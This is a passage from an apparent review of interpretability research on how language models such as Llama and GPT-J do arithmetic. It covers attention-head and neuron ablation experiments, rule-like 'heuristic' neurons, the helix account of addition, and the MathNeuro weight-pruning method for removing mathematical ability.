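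Results from GPT-J suggest that this varies by model and has little to do with multiplication itself. When Yu and Ananiadou repeated the experiment on GPT-J, zeroing either of two heads lowered multiplication accuracy from 71% to about 54%. Zeroing head 13.9 lowered subtraction from 78.6% to 41.8%, and zeroing head 14.14 lowered division from 51.5% to 34.4%. But none of the five most important heads lowered addition by more than 3 points from 97%. So the operation without a dominant head is multiplication in Llama-7B and addition in GPT-J. Subtraction also shares its main head with addition in Llama-7B but not in GPT-J. Anyone who wants to disable an operation this way would have to repeat the search for each model.

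Zhang and colleagues found heads common to all four operations, while Yu and Ananiadou found specialised ones. The two results are compatible, since a head can matter for all four operations but far more for one. Ablating head 15.9 in Llama-7B, for instance, lowers accuracy on all four, and most on division. One team replaced head outputs with averages and the other with zeros, and neither checked its heads with the other kind of ablation. Zeroing can do unrelated damage, but that damage would have to be specific to one operation to make a head look specialised.

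### Do the heads store facts or deliver operands?

Yu and Ananiadou propose that these heads store what the model needs for one-digit facts, such as 5 + 2 = 7. They point out that ablating head 17.22 has similar effects on one-, two- and three-digit addition, with relative falls of 46.5%, 58.4% and 52.5%. We would expect this if longer sums rely on the same one-digit facts.

Their other argument comes from a test of carrying. Llama-7B writes its answers one digit at a time. In 15 + 32 = 47, each digit of the answer needs only a one-digit sum, but in 15 + 37 = 52, the 5 also needs a carried 1. Yu and Ananiadou separated the two kinds of digit and measured the relative fall in accuracy for each after ablating one head per operation:

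| Operation | Digits without a carry | Digits with a carry |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 59.2% | 57.1% |
| Subtraction | 49.8% | 65.5% |
| Multiplication | 11.6% | 11.3% |
| Division | 63.6% | 75.2% |

For multiplication and division, they simply counted the last digit as having no carry and every other digit as having one. If the heads only handled carrying, the model should still have gotten the digits without a carry right after ablation, but it didn't. For subtraction and division, accuracy fell more on the digits with a carry, so the heads may also help with carrying, or those digits may just be easier to disrupt.

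The test rules out heads that only handle carrying, but it can't distinguish a head that stores arithmetic facts from one that moves the operands to the position where the model has to answer. If the 5 and the 2 never reach that position, the model can't produce the 7, with or without a carry and however long the numbers are. Both accounts therefore predict Yu and Ananiadou's results.

The way a head works makes it an unlikely place to store sums. Its output at the last token $T$ is a weighted total:

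$$o_T = \sum_{t \le T} \alpha_t \, W_{OV} h_t$$

An attention head's output is $\sum_t \alpha_t W_{OV} h_t$, where $h_t$ is the state at position $t$, $\alpha_t$ is how strongly the head attends to that position, and $W_{OV}$ is a fixed matrix. Each term depends on the content of one position. For 3 + 5, the head can add a vector for 3 to a vector for 5, but looking up the sum requires using both numbers together, and the neurons of an MLP are much better suited to that. A head could still pass on the result if an earlier layer had already combined the 3 and the 5 at one position.

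*All for One* tests whether Llama-3-8B needs to do this. The experiment replaced each token's state with the average state of the same token in the same position across many other sums. The state at "5" then still reflected that it was a 5 in a sum, but not which number came before it. With sums of three numbers, the model stayed accurate when this replacement covered everything up to layer 14, and failed when it also covered layer 15 (counting from 0). The experiment then let only the last token attend to the others, and only in layers 15 and 16. The model still got 99.5% of the sums it normally gets right, even though it could not add the first two numbers before they reached the last token. The result depends on the replacement values, since four other ways of isolating the tokens, including averages over random text, reduced accuracy to zero.

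Layers 15 and 16 have 64 heads between them. *All for One* also removed these from the otherwise intact model, always taking out the least important one that remained. For sums of three numbers, the results were:

| Heads removed so far | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 59 least important | 98.8% |
| and 15.31 | 90.6% |
| and 16.1 | 54.8% |
| and 15.13 | 6.6% |
| and 16.21 | 2.0% |
| and 15.3 | 0.8% |

Heads 16.21, 15.13 and 15.3 attend to the first, second and third number respectively, so it makes sense that the model fails without them. Accuracy was already close to zero before 16.21 and 15.3 were ablated, so the small drops at the end of the table don't mean that these heads matter less.

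In a different experiment on the same model, delivery ended at the same layer. Yan (2026), in *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3*, zeroed the attention output of every layer from a chosen layer to the last. Accuracy on three-digit additions stayed at or above 99.9% when the zeroing began at layer 18, but fell to about zero when it began at layer 17. Yan counts layers from 1, so Yan's layer 17 is layer 16 in *All for One*. After that layer, the model can finish the sum with its MLPs alone.

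Delivery is less concentrated in GPT-J. *All for One* had to let the last token look back for eight layers, and even then the model got only 65% of its usual additions right. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that 17 of GPT-J's 448 heads account for 80% of the effect of patching them all. They also looked at what the heads write. GPT-J represents a number partly as a point on a line and partly as positions on circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers, a shape they call a helix. They score how likely a head is to be moving the operands $a$ and $b$ as follows:

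$$c_{a,b} = \left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{DE}}{\mathrm{TE}}\right)\frac{\mathrm{helix}(a,b)}{\mathrm{helix}(a,b,a+b)}$$

TE is the head's total effect on the answer, and DE is the part that reaches the answer without passing through later components. The fraction on the right compares how well the operands alone explain the head's output with how well the operands and the sum together explain it. A head scores highly if it writes the operands and affects the answer mostly through later components. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that a small set of heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, moves the operands to the last token, where MLPs combine them. A few other heads write the sum.

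The same-result swaps by Stolfo and colleagues also favour the view that the heads deliver information to later layers. Yu and Ananiadou's neuron experiments fit this view too, because ablating head 17.22 makes later neurons that promote "8" fire less on 3 + 5.

The double dissociation is a problem for the delivery account. Division needs its operands as much as addition does, so a head that delivered them for every purpose should be equally necessary for both. Head 17.22 isn't, so it may deliver operands only when the prompt asks for addition or subtraction, or in a form that only these operations use. The patching results of Zhang and colleagues support this kind of selectivity. Their altered prompts contained the same numbers as the sums, so patching a head that copied numbers regardless of context should have changed nothing, yet heads that attend to the operands had some of the largest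 effects. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) broke attention in Llama-3.1-8B down into smaller units and found that those for arithmetic each fetch only certain operands, by several unrelated rules.

A head may also signal which operation later layers should perform. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) gave Gemma-2 9B examples of addition in which every answer was one too high, and suggests that certain heads write "add one" into the running state for later layers to carry out. If head 14.19 signalled division in this way, removing it would ruin division and spare addition, as Yu and Ananiadou observed. The wrong answers could reveal this, because a model without the signal might add or subtract instead, answering 72 / 8 with 80 or 64.

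On balance, the evidence favours heads that deliver operands, and perhaps instructions, for particular operations. If the heads stored arithmetic facts instead, their specialisation would be simpler to explain, since addition facts and division facts could be in different places, but multiplication would be hard to explain. Times tables are the most obvious one-digit facts to memorise, yet no single head is important for them in Llama-7B. A direct test would be to zero head 17.22 and ask the model to repeat the two numbers. Another would be to patch the head's output from one sum into a different sum with the same answer. This should still change how the model arrives at the answer if the head delivers operands, but should make no difference if it supplies a finished result.

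Blocking one route for the operands may not disable arithmetic, because the model may still be able to calculate if they arrive by another. In *All for One*, the restricted route through layers 15 and 16 was enough for every addition worded as "The sum of A and B is". When the same additions were presented as a story about cookies, it was enough for only 0.5% of them, although the intact model got 99.8% right. The model must use other connections for the story, and an ablation chosen using only plainly worded sums could leave those connections in place.

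### What the models could still do

Zhang and colleagues mostly report general abilities after extra training. Training only the 32 most important heads on mathematics raised the model's GSM8K score from 14.6% to 27.4% and left its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, almost unchanged at 46.4%. Training the whole model lowered its MMLU score by 5.5 points. This suggests that these heads can be changed without disturbing other knowledge, but removing a head is very different from improving it.

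They report one verbal test after ablation, in an appendix. On the humanities questions of MMLU, LLaMA2-7B scored 42.9% before they removed the key heads and 42.6% after. With four options per question, guessing gives 25%, so the model lost less than 2% of its ability above chance, compared with 69% of its sums. This is good evidence that the ablation didn't cause general damage. But it is only one test, on which the intact model did fairly poorly, and it doesn't show whether the model could still copy or compare numbers. Yu and Ananiadou report no verbal task after ablating heads, so their results show that ablation can impair some operations without impairing others, but not that it can impair arithmetic without impairing language.

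Newer work covers more abilities but gives a less clear result for arithmetic. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Mirrors*, divided questions into steps of eight kinds, including retrieving information, calculating and drawing inferences. They trained a classifier to identify the kind of step from the outputs of the heads, and took the heads that most influenced it. For calculation in Llama 3.1 8B, this gave 59 heads. They then reduced the output of these heads to a thousandth of its normal size and compared the effect with that of equally many random heads. On calculation steps, the scores for five models were:

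| Model | Random heads suppressed | Calculation heads suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.1% | 66.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 69.7% | 80.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 60.2% | 53.2% |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 36.3% | 16.9% |
| Yi 1.5 6B | 43.8% | 43.8% |

In Llama 3.2 3B, suppressing random heads did more harm than suppressing the chosen ones, and in Yi 1.5 6B there was no difference. By contrast, Llama 3.1 8B scored 84.7% on retrieval with random heads suppressed and 8.2% with the retrieval heads suppressed. Ma and colleagues suggest that some functions depend on a few distinct heads while others, like calculation, are spread more widely. Their method may also be partly responsible, because a classifier can pick up information in a head that the model doesn't use. The scores also count an answer as unaffected if it is close enough to the original in wording or meaning, so a change from "The total is 47" to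 "The total is 48" might not count as an effect.

Ma and colleagues did check the final number on 100 questions from GSM8K, where suppressing the calculation heads reduced accuracy from 82% to 38% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 94% to 34% in Qwen3 8B. In one example, a model still planned how to eliminate a variable from two equations but gave 27 × 4 as 100. Ma and colleagues don't report suppressing random heads for this test, so it isn't clear how much of the drop is specific to the calculation heads. A wrong final answer also needn't come from a failed calculation, because the models wrote out their working and *The Readout Shortcut* (2026) shows that some heads copy results already in the text. Ma and colleagues also found that suppressing the retrieval heads of Llama 3.1 8B throughout a series of steps reduced its score on later calculation steps to zero, because those steps relied on what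 the model had retrieved earlier.

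## Finding and ablating the neurons

If attention heads mostly move the operands, the neurons that combine those operands are a more direct target for ablation, but they are much harder to find. Llama-7B has 1,024 heads and 352,256 neurons, and most neurons have very little effect on any one sum. Ablating each head separately on 1,600 problems takes about 1.6 million runs of the model, while ablating each neuron would take over 560 million. Researchers therefore often estimate each neuron's effect with less computation, then ablate only the most promising ones.

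### Scoring a neuron

Yu and Ananiadou use a score that needs no extra runs. They take the running state $h$ at the last token, just before a neuron acts on it, and read off the probability of the answer $w$. Then they add the neuron's fixed vector $v$, scaled by its firing strength $a$, and read the probability again:

$$\text{score} = \log p(w \mid h + a v) - \log p(w \mid h)$$

If a neuron raises the probability of "8" from 10% to 20%, its score is log 2, or about 0.69. The score treats the neuron's layer as the model's last, so it is high for neurons that directly raise an answer's probability but misses those that work by activating later neurons.

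Patching captures both kinds of effect, because the rest of the model runs after the swap. Attribution patching is a fast estimate of the same thing. It multiplies the change in firing by the slope of the outcome $E$:

$$\Delta E \approx (a_{\text{altered}} - a_{\text{original}}) \cdot \frac{\partial E}{\partial a}$$

One backward pass through the network gives the slopes for all neurons. The hypothetical neuron from earlier has a slope of 0.5 logits per unit of firing, so when its firing drops from 6 to 2, the estimated effect is −2 logits. The estimate is only reliable if the slope stays roughly constant over that drop. If later layers react only when the firing drops below 3, the slope at 6 is zero and the method misses the neuron.

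Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, combine the two methods. They use attribution patching to pick 2,000 candidates per layer, about a seventh of the layer's neurons in Llama-3-8B, then rerank these with exact patching and keep the top 200. They pick the candidates by average effect plus one standard deviation, which favors neurons that matter a lot for some sums and not at all for others.

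### A new set of neurons for every sum

Yu and Ananiadou looked for neurons that depend on head 17.22, whose removal more than halves Llama-7B's accuracy on addition. For each sum, they scored every neuron with and without this head and ranked the neurons by how far their scores fell. On 3 + 5, three of the most affected neurons were in layers 19, 25 and 28. The vector of the layer-28 neuron is closest to the tokens "8", "eight", "VIII", "huit", "acht" and "otto". Its activation is 6.2 in the intact model and 0.95 without the head.

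They then ablated the top neurons for every one-digit addition and subtraction. As a test of sufficiency, they also did the reverse and ablated all the other neurons in layers 17 to 31, of which there are about 165,000. The falls in accuracy were:

| Top neurons per sum | Top neurons ablated | All other deep neurons ablated |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | 100% | 3.9% |
| 50 | 96.0% | 7.8% |
| 30 | 89.5% | 13.2% |
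| 20 | 86.8% | 18.4% |
| 10 | 68.4% | 38.2% |

So for each one-digit sum, a tiny fraction of the deep neurons is necessary and almost sufficient. But Yu and Ananiadou picked a new set for each sum, so they haven't found a single set of 99 neurons whose removal stops the model from adding. The set for 3 + 5 includes neurons that promote "8", which the model doesn't need for 2 + 4. Disabling arithmetic requires one fixed set that also works on sums not used to choose it.

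The selection is also nearly circular. Yu and Ananiadou pick neurons that raise the probability of "8" and then show that the model can't answer "8" without them. A neuron that promotes "huit" and "acht" as well as "8" may well be active whenever the model is about to write the number eight, for instance when it says how many legs a spider has, but they don't test this. If it is, ablating it damages the model's ability to name a number, whether or not the model calculated it.

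The separation is less clear for other operations and models. On one-digit division, ablating the top 99 neurons lowered accuracy by 84.6%, but ablating all the others still lowered it by 48.7%. For subtraction in GPT-J, the corresponding drops were 58.4% and 37.5%. In these cases, much of the computation must happen outside the selected neurons.

Yu and Ananiadou used a fixed set of neurons in the first 16 layers. They passed each neuron's vector through the matrices that attention heads apply when they copy information, and checked which tokens the result resembled. They selected 1,953 neurons, about 1% of those layers, for which at least two of the top 50 tokens related to numbers or operations. Zeroing them lowered accuracy on one-digit addition and subtraction by 53.9%, compared with 2.6% for 1,953 random neurons from the same layers. Zeroing 10,426 neurons selected with a looser criterion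 lowered it by 68.4%.

The ablation is a real lesion, and it targets the same neurons for every sum. However, the criterion selects for number words, so the damaged model may fail to read "3" and "5" rather than fail to add them. Asking it to repeat the two numbers would help distinguish these failures.

### Neurons as rules of thumb

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined what the important neurons respond to. They tested Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J on bare prompts such as "226 - 68 =", covering all four operations with operands up to 300. To locate components, they used only the problems that each model answered correctly.

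Nikankin and colleagues began by patching whole MLPs and heads. In Llama-3-8B, the resulting circuit contains the MLPs and a few heads (six each for addition, subtraction and division, and twenty for multiplication). Heads 15.13 and 16.21 are among them, as in *All for One*. When they replaced each component outside the circuit with its average output, the circuit had a faithfulness of 0.96. The classifiers they trained to read the answer from the running state worked well only at the last token, from layer 16 on.

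Next, they patched the neurons from that layer onwards one by one. Keeping the top 200 neurons per layer (about 1.5%), or 3,200 per operation, and setting the others in those layers to their average values was enough for high faithfulness. On average, the neurons shared by two operations make up 54% of their combined set. *Modular Arithmetic*, which ranks neurons separately for each digit of the answer, found less overlap between addition and subtraction, from 2% to 36% of the top 50 depending on the layer and digit. Ablating the main addition neurons may therefore leave much of subtraction working.

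Many of the neurons turned out to follow simple rules, which Nikankin and colleagues call heuristics:

| Type | The neuron fires when | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Range | An operand or the result is in some interval | Result from 150 to 180 |
| Modulo | An operand or the result leaves a certain remainder | Result divisible by 8 |
| Pattern | An operand or the result has certain digits | Result with 6 in the tens place |
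| Identical operands | Both operands are equal | 68 − 68, promoting "0" |
| Multiple results (division only) | The result is one of a few unrelated numbers | 4, 5 or 7 |

A neuron counts as following a rule if the sums on which it is most active overlap by at least 60% with the sums that fit the rule. By this standard, 91% of the important neurons follow at least one rule, and many follow several.

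### Working through 226 − 68

In layer 0 of Llama-3-8B, one neuron fires for numbers above 100 and another for numbers ending in 8, so the model marks 226 as large and 68 as ending in 8 before combining them. Once this information reaches the "=" position, some neurons respond to only one operand and write features that later neurons can use, while others respond to the combination and directly raise the logits of suitable answers. For example, neuron 12439 in layer 24 fires on subtractions whose results are between 150 and 180 and promotes numbers in that range.

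That neuron can't distinguish 158 from the 30 other numbers it promotes, but several such rules can do so together. Suppose four groups of neurons each add 1 to the logit of every answer that fits their rule (the real contributions vary):

| Answer | 150 to 180 | Tens digit 5 | Last digit 8 | Even | Total | Without "last digit 8" | Without "even" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
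| 156 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 168 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 258 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 157 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The intact model answers 158. Without the "last digit 8" neurons, 158 ties with 150, 152, 154 and 156, so the model may well get the answer wrong. The same ablation does not affect 226 − 70 = 156, because those neurons would not have fired on that problem. If the "even" neurons are removed instead, 158 still ranks first, because another rule favors numbers that end in 8. Ablating one type of heuristic should therefore harm performance on only some of the problems that fit it.

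### Knocking out the heuristics

Nikankin and colleagues tested this prediction by zeroing all the neurons of one heuristic at a time in Llama-3-8B. They compared 100 sums that fit the heuristic with 100 that didn't. On the sums that fit, accuracy fell by an average of 29 points, from 95%. For most heuristics, it fell less on the other sums. The researchers say the drop wasn't larger because some neurons don't fire on every sum that fits their heuristic, and because each sum also gets support from other heuristics.

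In a second experiment, they worked out which heuristics apply to a given sum and zeroed the best-matching neurons from all of them. In all four models, this lowered accuracy far more than zeroing equally many neurons whose heuristics didn't apply. In Pythia, zeroing 25 neurons per layer was enough to bring accuracy close to zero. The control is strict because it uses other arithmetic neurons. But choosing which neurons to ablate requires knowing the operands and the right answer, so the ablated set again differs for each sum. The first experiment used a fixed set for each heuristic, and the model still got about two-thirds of the matching sums right.

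The heuristics also help explain the intact model's errors. Sums that Llama-3-8B gets wrong have slightly more matching neurons than those it gets right, but these neurons add less in total to the right answer's logit. The heuristics don't seem to replace an earlier method during training. Nikankin and colleagues repeated the second experiment on versions of Pythia saved between step 23,000, when it first did arithmetic well, and the end of training at step 143,000. Ablating the matching neurons ruined accuracy in every version.

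### Addition as rotation

Kantamneni and Tegmark give a rival account of addition, based on the helix, made up of circles and a line, that represents each number. On the circle that repeats every 10 numbers, 27 is seven-tenths of the way round and 64 is four-tenths. Adding these gives eleven-tenths, which is the same position as one-tenth, so the sum, 91, must end in 1. The other circles and the line determine the rest of the answer. In GPT-J, they found that the MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 mostly turn it into an answer.

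Kantamneni and Tegmark used attribution patching to rank GPT-J's neurons. When they kept the top 1% (4,587 neurons) and set the rest to their average values, the model still got 80% of prompts right. The input to these top neurons varies in waves with $a$, $b$ and $a + b$, mostly with the same periods as the helix. Replacing the real inputs with fitted waves preserved about 75% of the performance. However, they could not isolate the step that combines the two rotations, and the helix for the sum explains less of what happens in Llama-3.1-8B.

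If the helix account is right, removing the helix from the running state at an operand should do about as much harm as removing the whole state, and in GPT-J it did. Removing all the neurons of one period should affect sums of every kind, because each circle helps determine every answer. If the heuristics account is right, by contrast, removing the neurons for answers ending in 8 should mostly affect sums that end in 8. The helix is also partly redundant, because whether a number is even and its remainder after division by 5 together determine its last digit. A model might therefore still add correctly without the circle of period 10.

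In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) come close to testing this. They found 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B whose vectors point strongly into the part of the running state that carries the sum. The neurons form groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Two of the neurons track whether the result is odd or even, and zeroing only these two shifted probability from the right answer to its neighbours, such as from 8 to 7 and 9. Losing the circle of period 2 should have this effect, but the heuristics account also includes neurons for odd and even results, so the experiment doesn't refute it.

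The two accounts overlap, since a neuron that fires for every result ending in 8 has a period of 10. They differ in whether such neurons act as separate rules or jointly specify a position on a circle. An experimenter could test this by ablating a few neurons from one of these groups and checking whether the errors are confined to certain last digits.

### A fixed set that disables addition

In *Fine-Grained Manipulation of Arithmetic Neurons*, Du, Zheng and colleagues (2025) selected a single set of neurons for addition in general, unlike the sum-by-sum experiments. They patched every neuron in layers 16 to 31 of Llama-3-8B, averaged the effects over many additions, and kept the top 320, which is 0.14% of the neurons in those layers. Zeroing these neurons lowered accuracy on addition from 92.0% to 0.3%. When they zeroed 320 random neurons instead, accuracy averaged 92.1% over three draws.

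This is the clearest evidence in these studies that addition depends on a small, fixed set of neurons. It would be stronger with a second kind of ablation and a stricter control than random neurons. Du and colleagues tested only additions where each number is a single token.

Du and colleagues had less success in matching the neurons to simple rules. Using the method of Nikankin and colleagues, they matched only 66 of the 320, partly because they considered only rules about the digits of the result. But a trained classifier could predict each digit of the answer from the activations of all 320 neurons with over 90% accuracy, so many of the unmatched neurons probably carry some information about the digits without following a simple rule. They then used the classifier's weights to rank the neurons for each digit. For example, zeroing up to 50 of the top neurons for a last digit of 6 sharply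 reduced accuracy on sums ending in 6 and had only a mild effect on other sums.

They also steered the model towards chosen wrong answers. To turn 120 + 16 = 136 into 137, they zeroed the top 50 neurons for a last digit of 6, then set the top 50 for a last digit of 7 to their average activation on sums that end in 7. Across all pairs of digits, this worked in 81.4% of cases for the last digit and 68.1% for the tens digit, but only 39.0% for the hundreds digit, where they used 100 neurons. Success also depended on the pair, as changing a final 0 to a 2 worked 95.2% of the time but changing it to a 4 worked only 29.9%. In the 3-billion- and 70-billion-parameter models, the average success rate for the last digit was below 50%.

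Steering the model to a particular wrong answer is stronger evidence than making it fail a sum, because general damage can cause errors but would rarely produce the answer the experimenter chose. The result doesn't show that these neurons do the adding, since they might select the numeral to write after earlier neurons have computed the sum. If the same intervention turned 136 into 137 when the model was only copying a number, that would suggest the neurons are involved in writing numerals in general. Du and colleagues don't report such a test.

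### Symbols, code and word problems

A fixed set of neurons is of limited use if ablating it only disables sums written as "120 + 16 =", so Naganna and colleagues looked for neurons that matter however the problem is worded. They wrote the same calculations as symbols, Python code and short word problems, and ranked the neurons separately for each format in Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.2-1B. For each operation and format, they used 100 problems to rank the neurons and another 100 to test them.

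The three formats shared the largest proportion of neurons among the top 50 to 100 per layer, and this proportion shrank as lower-ranked neurons were included. In Llama-3-8B, the shared set classified for addition had 784 neurons, and the sets for the other operations had between 733 and 803. These neurons tend to follow similar rules in each format, although only 31% follow exactly the same types of rule in all three.

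Naganna and colleagues then ran two ablation tests, replacing neurons' activations with their averages. In the keep-only test, they ablated every neuron from layer 16 onwards except the shared ones. Faithfulness for addition and subtraction nearly matched the full model's when they drew the shared set from the top 100 to 500 neurons per layer. Multiplication and division needed larger sets. In the knockout test, they ablated only the shared neurons, and faithfulness fell quickly. Ablating the same number of random neurons had little effect.

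A third experiment tested problems that a model solves in one format but not in another. For example, Llama-3-8B gets 97% of eligible multiplications right in code but only 75% in symbols. For such problems, Naganna and colleagues copied the activations of the shared neurons at the last token from the successful run into the failed one. With sets drawn from about the top 50 neurons per layer, this corrected over 97% of failed additions and subtractions written in symbols, whether the successful run was in code or in words, and 80 to 85% of failed multiplications. Copying the activations of random neurons corrected almost none.

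They conclude that the failures come from different activity in the same circuit, not from different circuits. The transfer shows only that late layers can use the same neurons to produce an answer in any of the three formats. By the last token of the successful run, these neurons already carry the right answer, so copying their activity can supply it whatever went wrong in the failed run, including a failure to deliver the operands.

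Ablating the shared neurons interferes with arithmetic in all three formats, so these neurons are a better target than the attention route that *All for One* found for plainly worded sums.

The tests of necessity and sufficiency cover only the MLPs of the later layers. Naganna and colleagues left all attention heads and the earlier MLPs intact, so the shared neurons are sufficient only if the rest of the network has already prepared their input. Their measure of faithfulness is also lenient. Like Nikankin and colleagues, they use the same formula as *MIB*, but replace the difference between logits with the right answer's logit divided by the highest logit. Suppose this ratio is 1 for the full model and 0.5 with everything ablated. If a circuit gives the right answer a logit of 19 and a wrong one a logit of 20, the ratio is 0.95 and faithfulness is 0.9, although the model gets the sum wrong.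 If this happened on every sum, a circuit with 90% faithfulness would have an accuracy of zero. A drop in faithfulness after a knockout also doesn't show how many sums the model now fails. The 92.0% and 0.3% reported by Du and colleagues are easier to interpret because they are accuracies.

### Do these ablations spare other abilities?

Naganna and colleagues write that ablating arithmetic neurons leaves many non-arithmetic abilities "comparatively unaffected". They attribute this to earlier work, citing Nikankin and colleagues and Du and colleagues in the same passage. Neither group measured this. Nikankin and colleagues compared sums that fit a heuristic with sums that don't, and Du and colleagues compared arithmetic neurons with random ones. All three groups tested only arithmetic questions. The claim could still be true, since removing 320 neurons is a small change to a large model, but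 these experiments provide no evidence for it.

Feucht and colleagues did test tasks that don't look like sums, such as "What month is six months after August?" They zeroed their 28 neurons and measured accuracy on weekdays, months and hours as well as on plain addition:

| Task | Chance | Before | After | Relative drop above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.5% | 94.6% | 24.1% | 75% |
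| Weekdays | 14.3% | 91.8% | 40.8% | 66% |
| Months | 8.3% | 81.3% | 36.8% | 61% |
| Hours | 4.2% | 93.1% | 50.7% | 48% |

Ablation hurt accuracy on the calendar tasks nearly as much as on the sums because the model solves them by adding. To find the month six months after August, it computes 8 + 6 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. Feucht and colleagues confirmed this by taking the part of the running state that carries the result in the August question and patching it into an unrelated sum. The model then answered 14, or sometimes 114. The damage therefore doesn't show that the neurons do anything besides adding, but removing these 28 neurons to disable sums also disables much of the model's ability to work out dates and times.

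## Methods designed to remove mathematics and spare other abilities

In the experiments described so far, researchers chose heads and neurons by their effect on sums and rarely checked what else those components do. Another approach is to compare mathematics with other text from the start and remove only what matters for mathematics alone. MathNeuro, the method introduced in *Math Neurosurgery* (Christ, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024), does this with individual weights, the numbers that set how strongly one unit of the network affects another.

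Ablating individual weights gives finer control than ablating whole neurons. A neuron in Llama-3-8B has over 12,000 weights, and some may matter for arithmetic while others matter for other abilities. *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (2025) found that ablating selected weights was "dramatically better" than ablating whole neurons for removing an unwanted capability, although finding the targets with a backward pass through the network worked even better.

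### Subtracting one list of weights from another

MathNeuro needs a set of mathematics problems and a set of other text, and works as follows:

1. Run the model on the mathematics problems, and score each weight in the attention and MLP blocks by its size times the strength of its input.
2. List the top K% of weights in each layer.
3. Make a second list in the same way from the other text.
4. Cross off the mathematics list every weight that is also on the second list.
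5. Set the remaining weights to zero.

In symbols, the score and the final selection are

$$S_{ij} = \sum_{k=1}^{N} |W_{ij}| \cdot \lVert X_j^{k} \rVert_2, \qquad T_{\text{math}} = \mathrm{Top}_K^{\text{math}} \setminus \mathrm{Top}_K^{\text{other}}$$

$W_{ij}$ is the weight from input $j$ to unit $i$, and $\lVert X_j^k \rVert_2$ measures the strength of input $j$ across all tokens of sample $k$. The backslash means "on the first list but not on the second". The score comes from Wanda, which shrinks models by deleting the weights with the lowest scores, whereas MathNeuro uses the weights with the highest scores.

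This takes little computation, but the score doesn't measure whether a weight affects the answer, because a weight may carry a strong signal that later layers don't use. The scores therefore only pick out candidates, as patching does for heads. Setting the candidate weights to zero (pruning them) tests whether they affect the answer.

Here is an example with six invented weights:

| Weight | Size | Input on mathematics | Input on other text | Mathematics score | Other score |
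|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 4 | 4 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| B | 0.5 | 6 | 1 | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.2 | 9 | 2 | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| D | 0.8 | 3 | 5 | 2.4 | 4.0 |
| E | 0.6 | 1 | 3 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| F | 0.1 | 5 | 6 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

If K is 50%, each list has three weights. The mathematics list is A, B and D, and the list for other text is D, A and E, so MathNeuro zeroes only B. Without the subtraction, it would also zero A and D, the two most important weights for other text.

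The result depends heavily on K. With lists of three, MathNeuro keeps C, although C's score is 4.5 times as high on mathematics as on other text. With lists of five, B is on both lists, so MathNeuro keeps B and zeroes C instead. With lists of six, it zeroes nothing. A larger K therefore doesn't always remove more, and the experimenter has to find a good value by trial and error.

### Results in five models

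Christ and colleagues tested Phi 1.5, Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B, and the 1B and 3B versions of Llama 3.2. The mathematics samples came from GSM8K, and the other text came from either MMLU or RACE, a set of reading comprehension questions. In each run, they scored the weights on 500 samples from each set, pruned the model and tested it on 200 GSM8K problems. They repeated this five times with different samples. The prompts included eight worked examples, and the models wrote out their steps before answering.

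The experiments compared MathNeuro with three alternatives: pruning by Wanda's scores without the subtraction, pruning the same number of random weights, and LAPE, which finds neurons specific to one human language by how often they fire on text in that language. MathNeuro and Wanda both wiped out performance on GSM8K in all five models. Wanda also destroyed performance on RACE and MMLU, while MathNeuro lowered those scores about as much as random pruning did. LAPE gave inconsistent results. Most weights that score highly on mathematics evidently score highly on other text too, so the subtraction is needed to spare other abilities.

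In Llama 3.2 1B, the pruned weights made up 1.84% of the model when RACE was the comparison text and 1.51% when it was MMLU. Christ and colleagues describe them as responsible for nearly all of the model's mathematics performance. This means that the model needs these weights for mathematics, but it must also need many of the other 98%, if only to read the problem. The set is not especially small either. It has about 20 million weights, while the 320 neurons that Llama-3-8B, a much larger model, needs for addition have about 4 million in total.

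The selected weights were spread roughly evenly over the layers, which Christ and colleagues take as a sign that mathematical reasoning is spread throughout the model's parameters. The experiments on plain sums pointed to particular layers instead. Both findings may be right, since word problems involve more than sums. But the even spread is partly a product of the method, because MathNeuro takes the same percentage of candidates from every layer, and a layer can contribute fewer weights only if its two lists overlap more.

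With at least 100 samples, the method selected roughly 95% or more of the same weights from two different random sets. Using just one mathematics problem and one piece of other text still removed most of the mathematics performance, but it harmed the other tasks more than using 500 samples did. One problem contains only a few sums, so the method probably detects features that most GSM8K problems share, such as numerals or step-by-step solutions.

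Christ and colleagues also tried eight tasks that they hadn't used for selection. The pruned models failed at the three mathematical tasks, EGSM (school word problems), MATH (competition problems) and MathQA (multiple-choice word problems). They mostly kept their performance on three tests of common sense and on predicting encyclopaedia text. The results on the eighth task, a test of reasoning about dialogues, are uninformative because no pruning method changed the scores and the intact models were probably guessing. Choosing the weights with MATH problems instead of GSM8K gave much the same results.

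Multiplying the selected weights by 1.1 (1.01 in the largest model) had the opposite effect, slightly raising GSM8K scores by 3 to 6 percentage points (6 to 12 more correct answers on 200 problems). RACE and MMLU scores did not change. Scaling random weights also helped in some models, but less consistently.

### How much the other tasks lose

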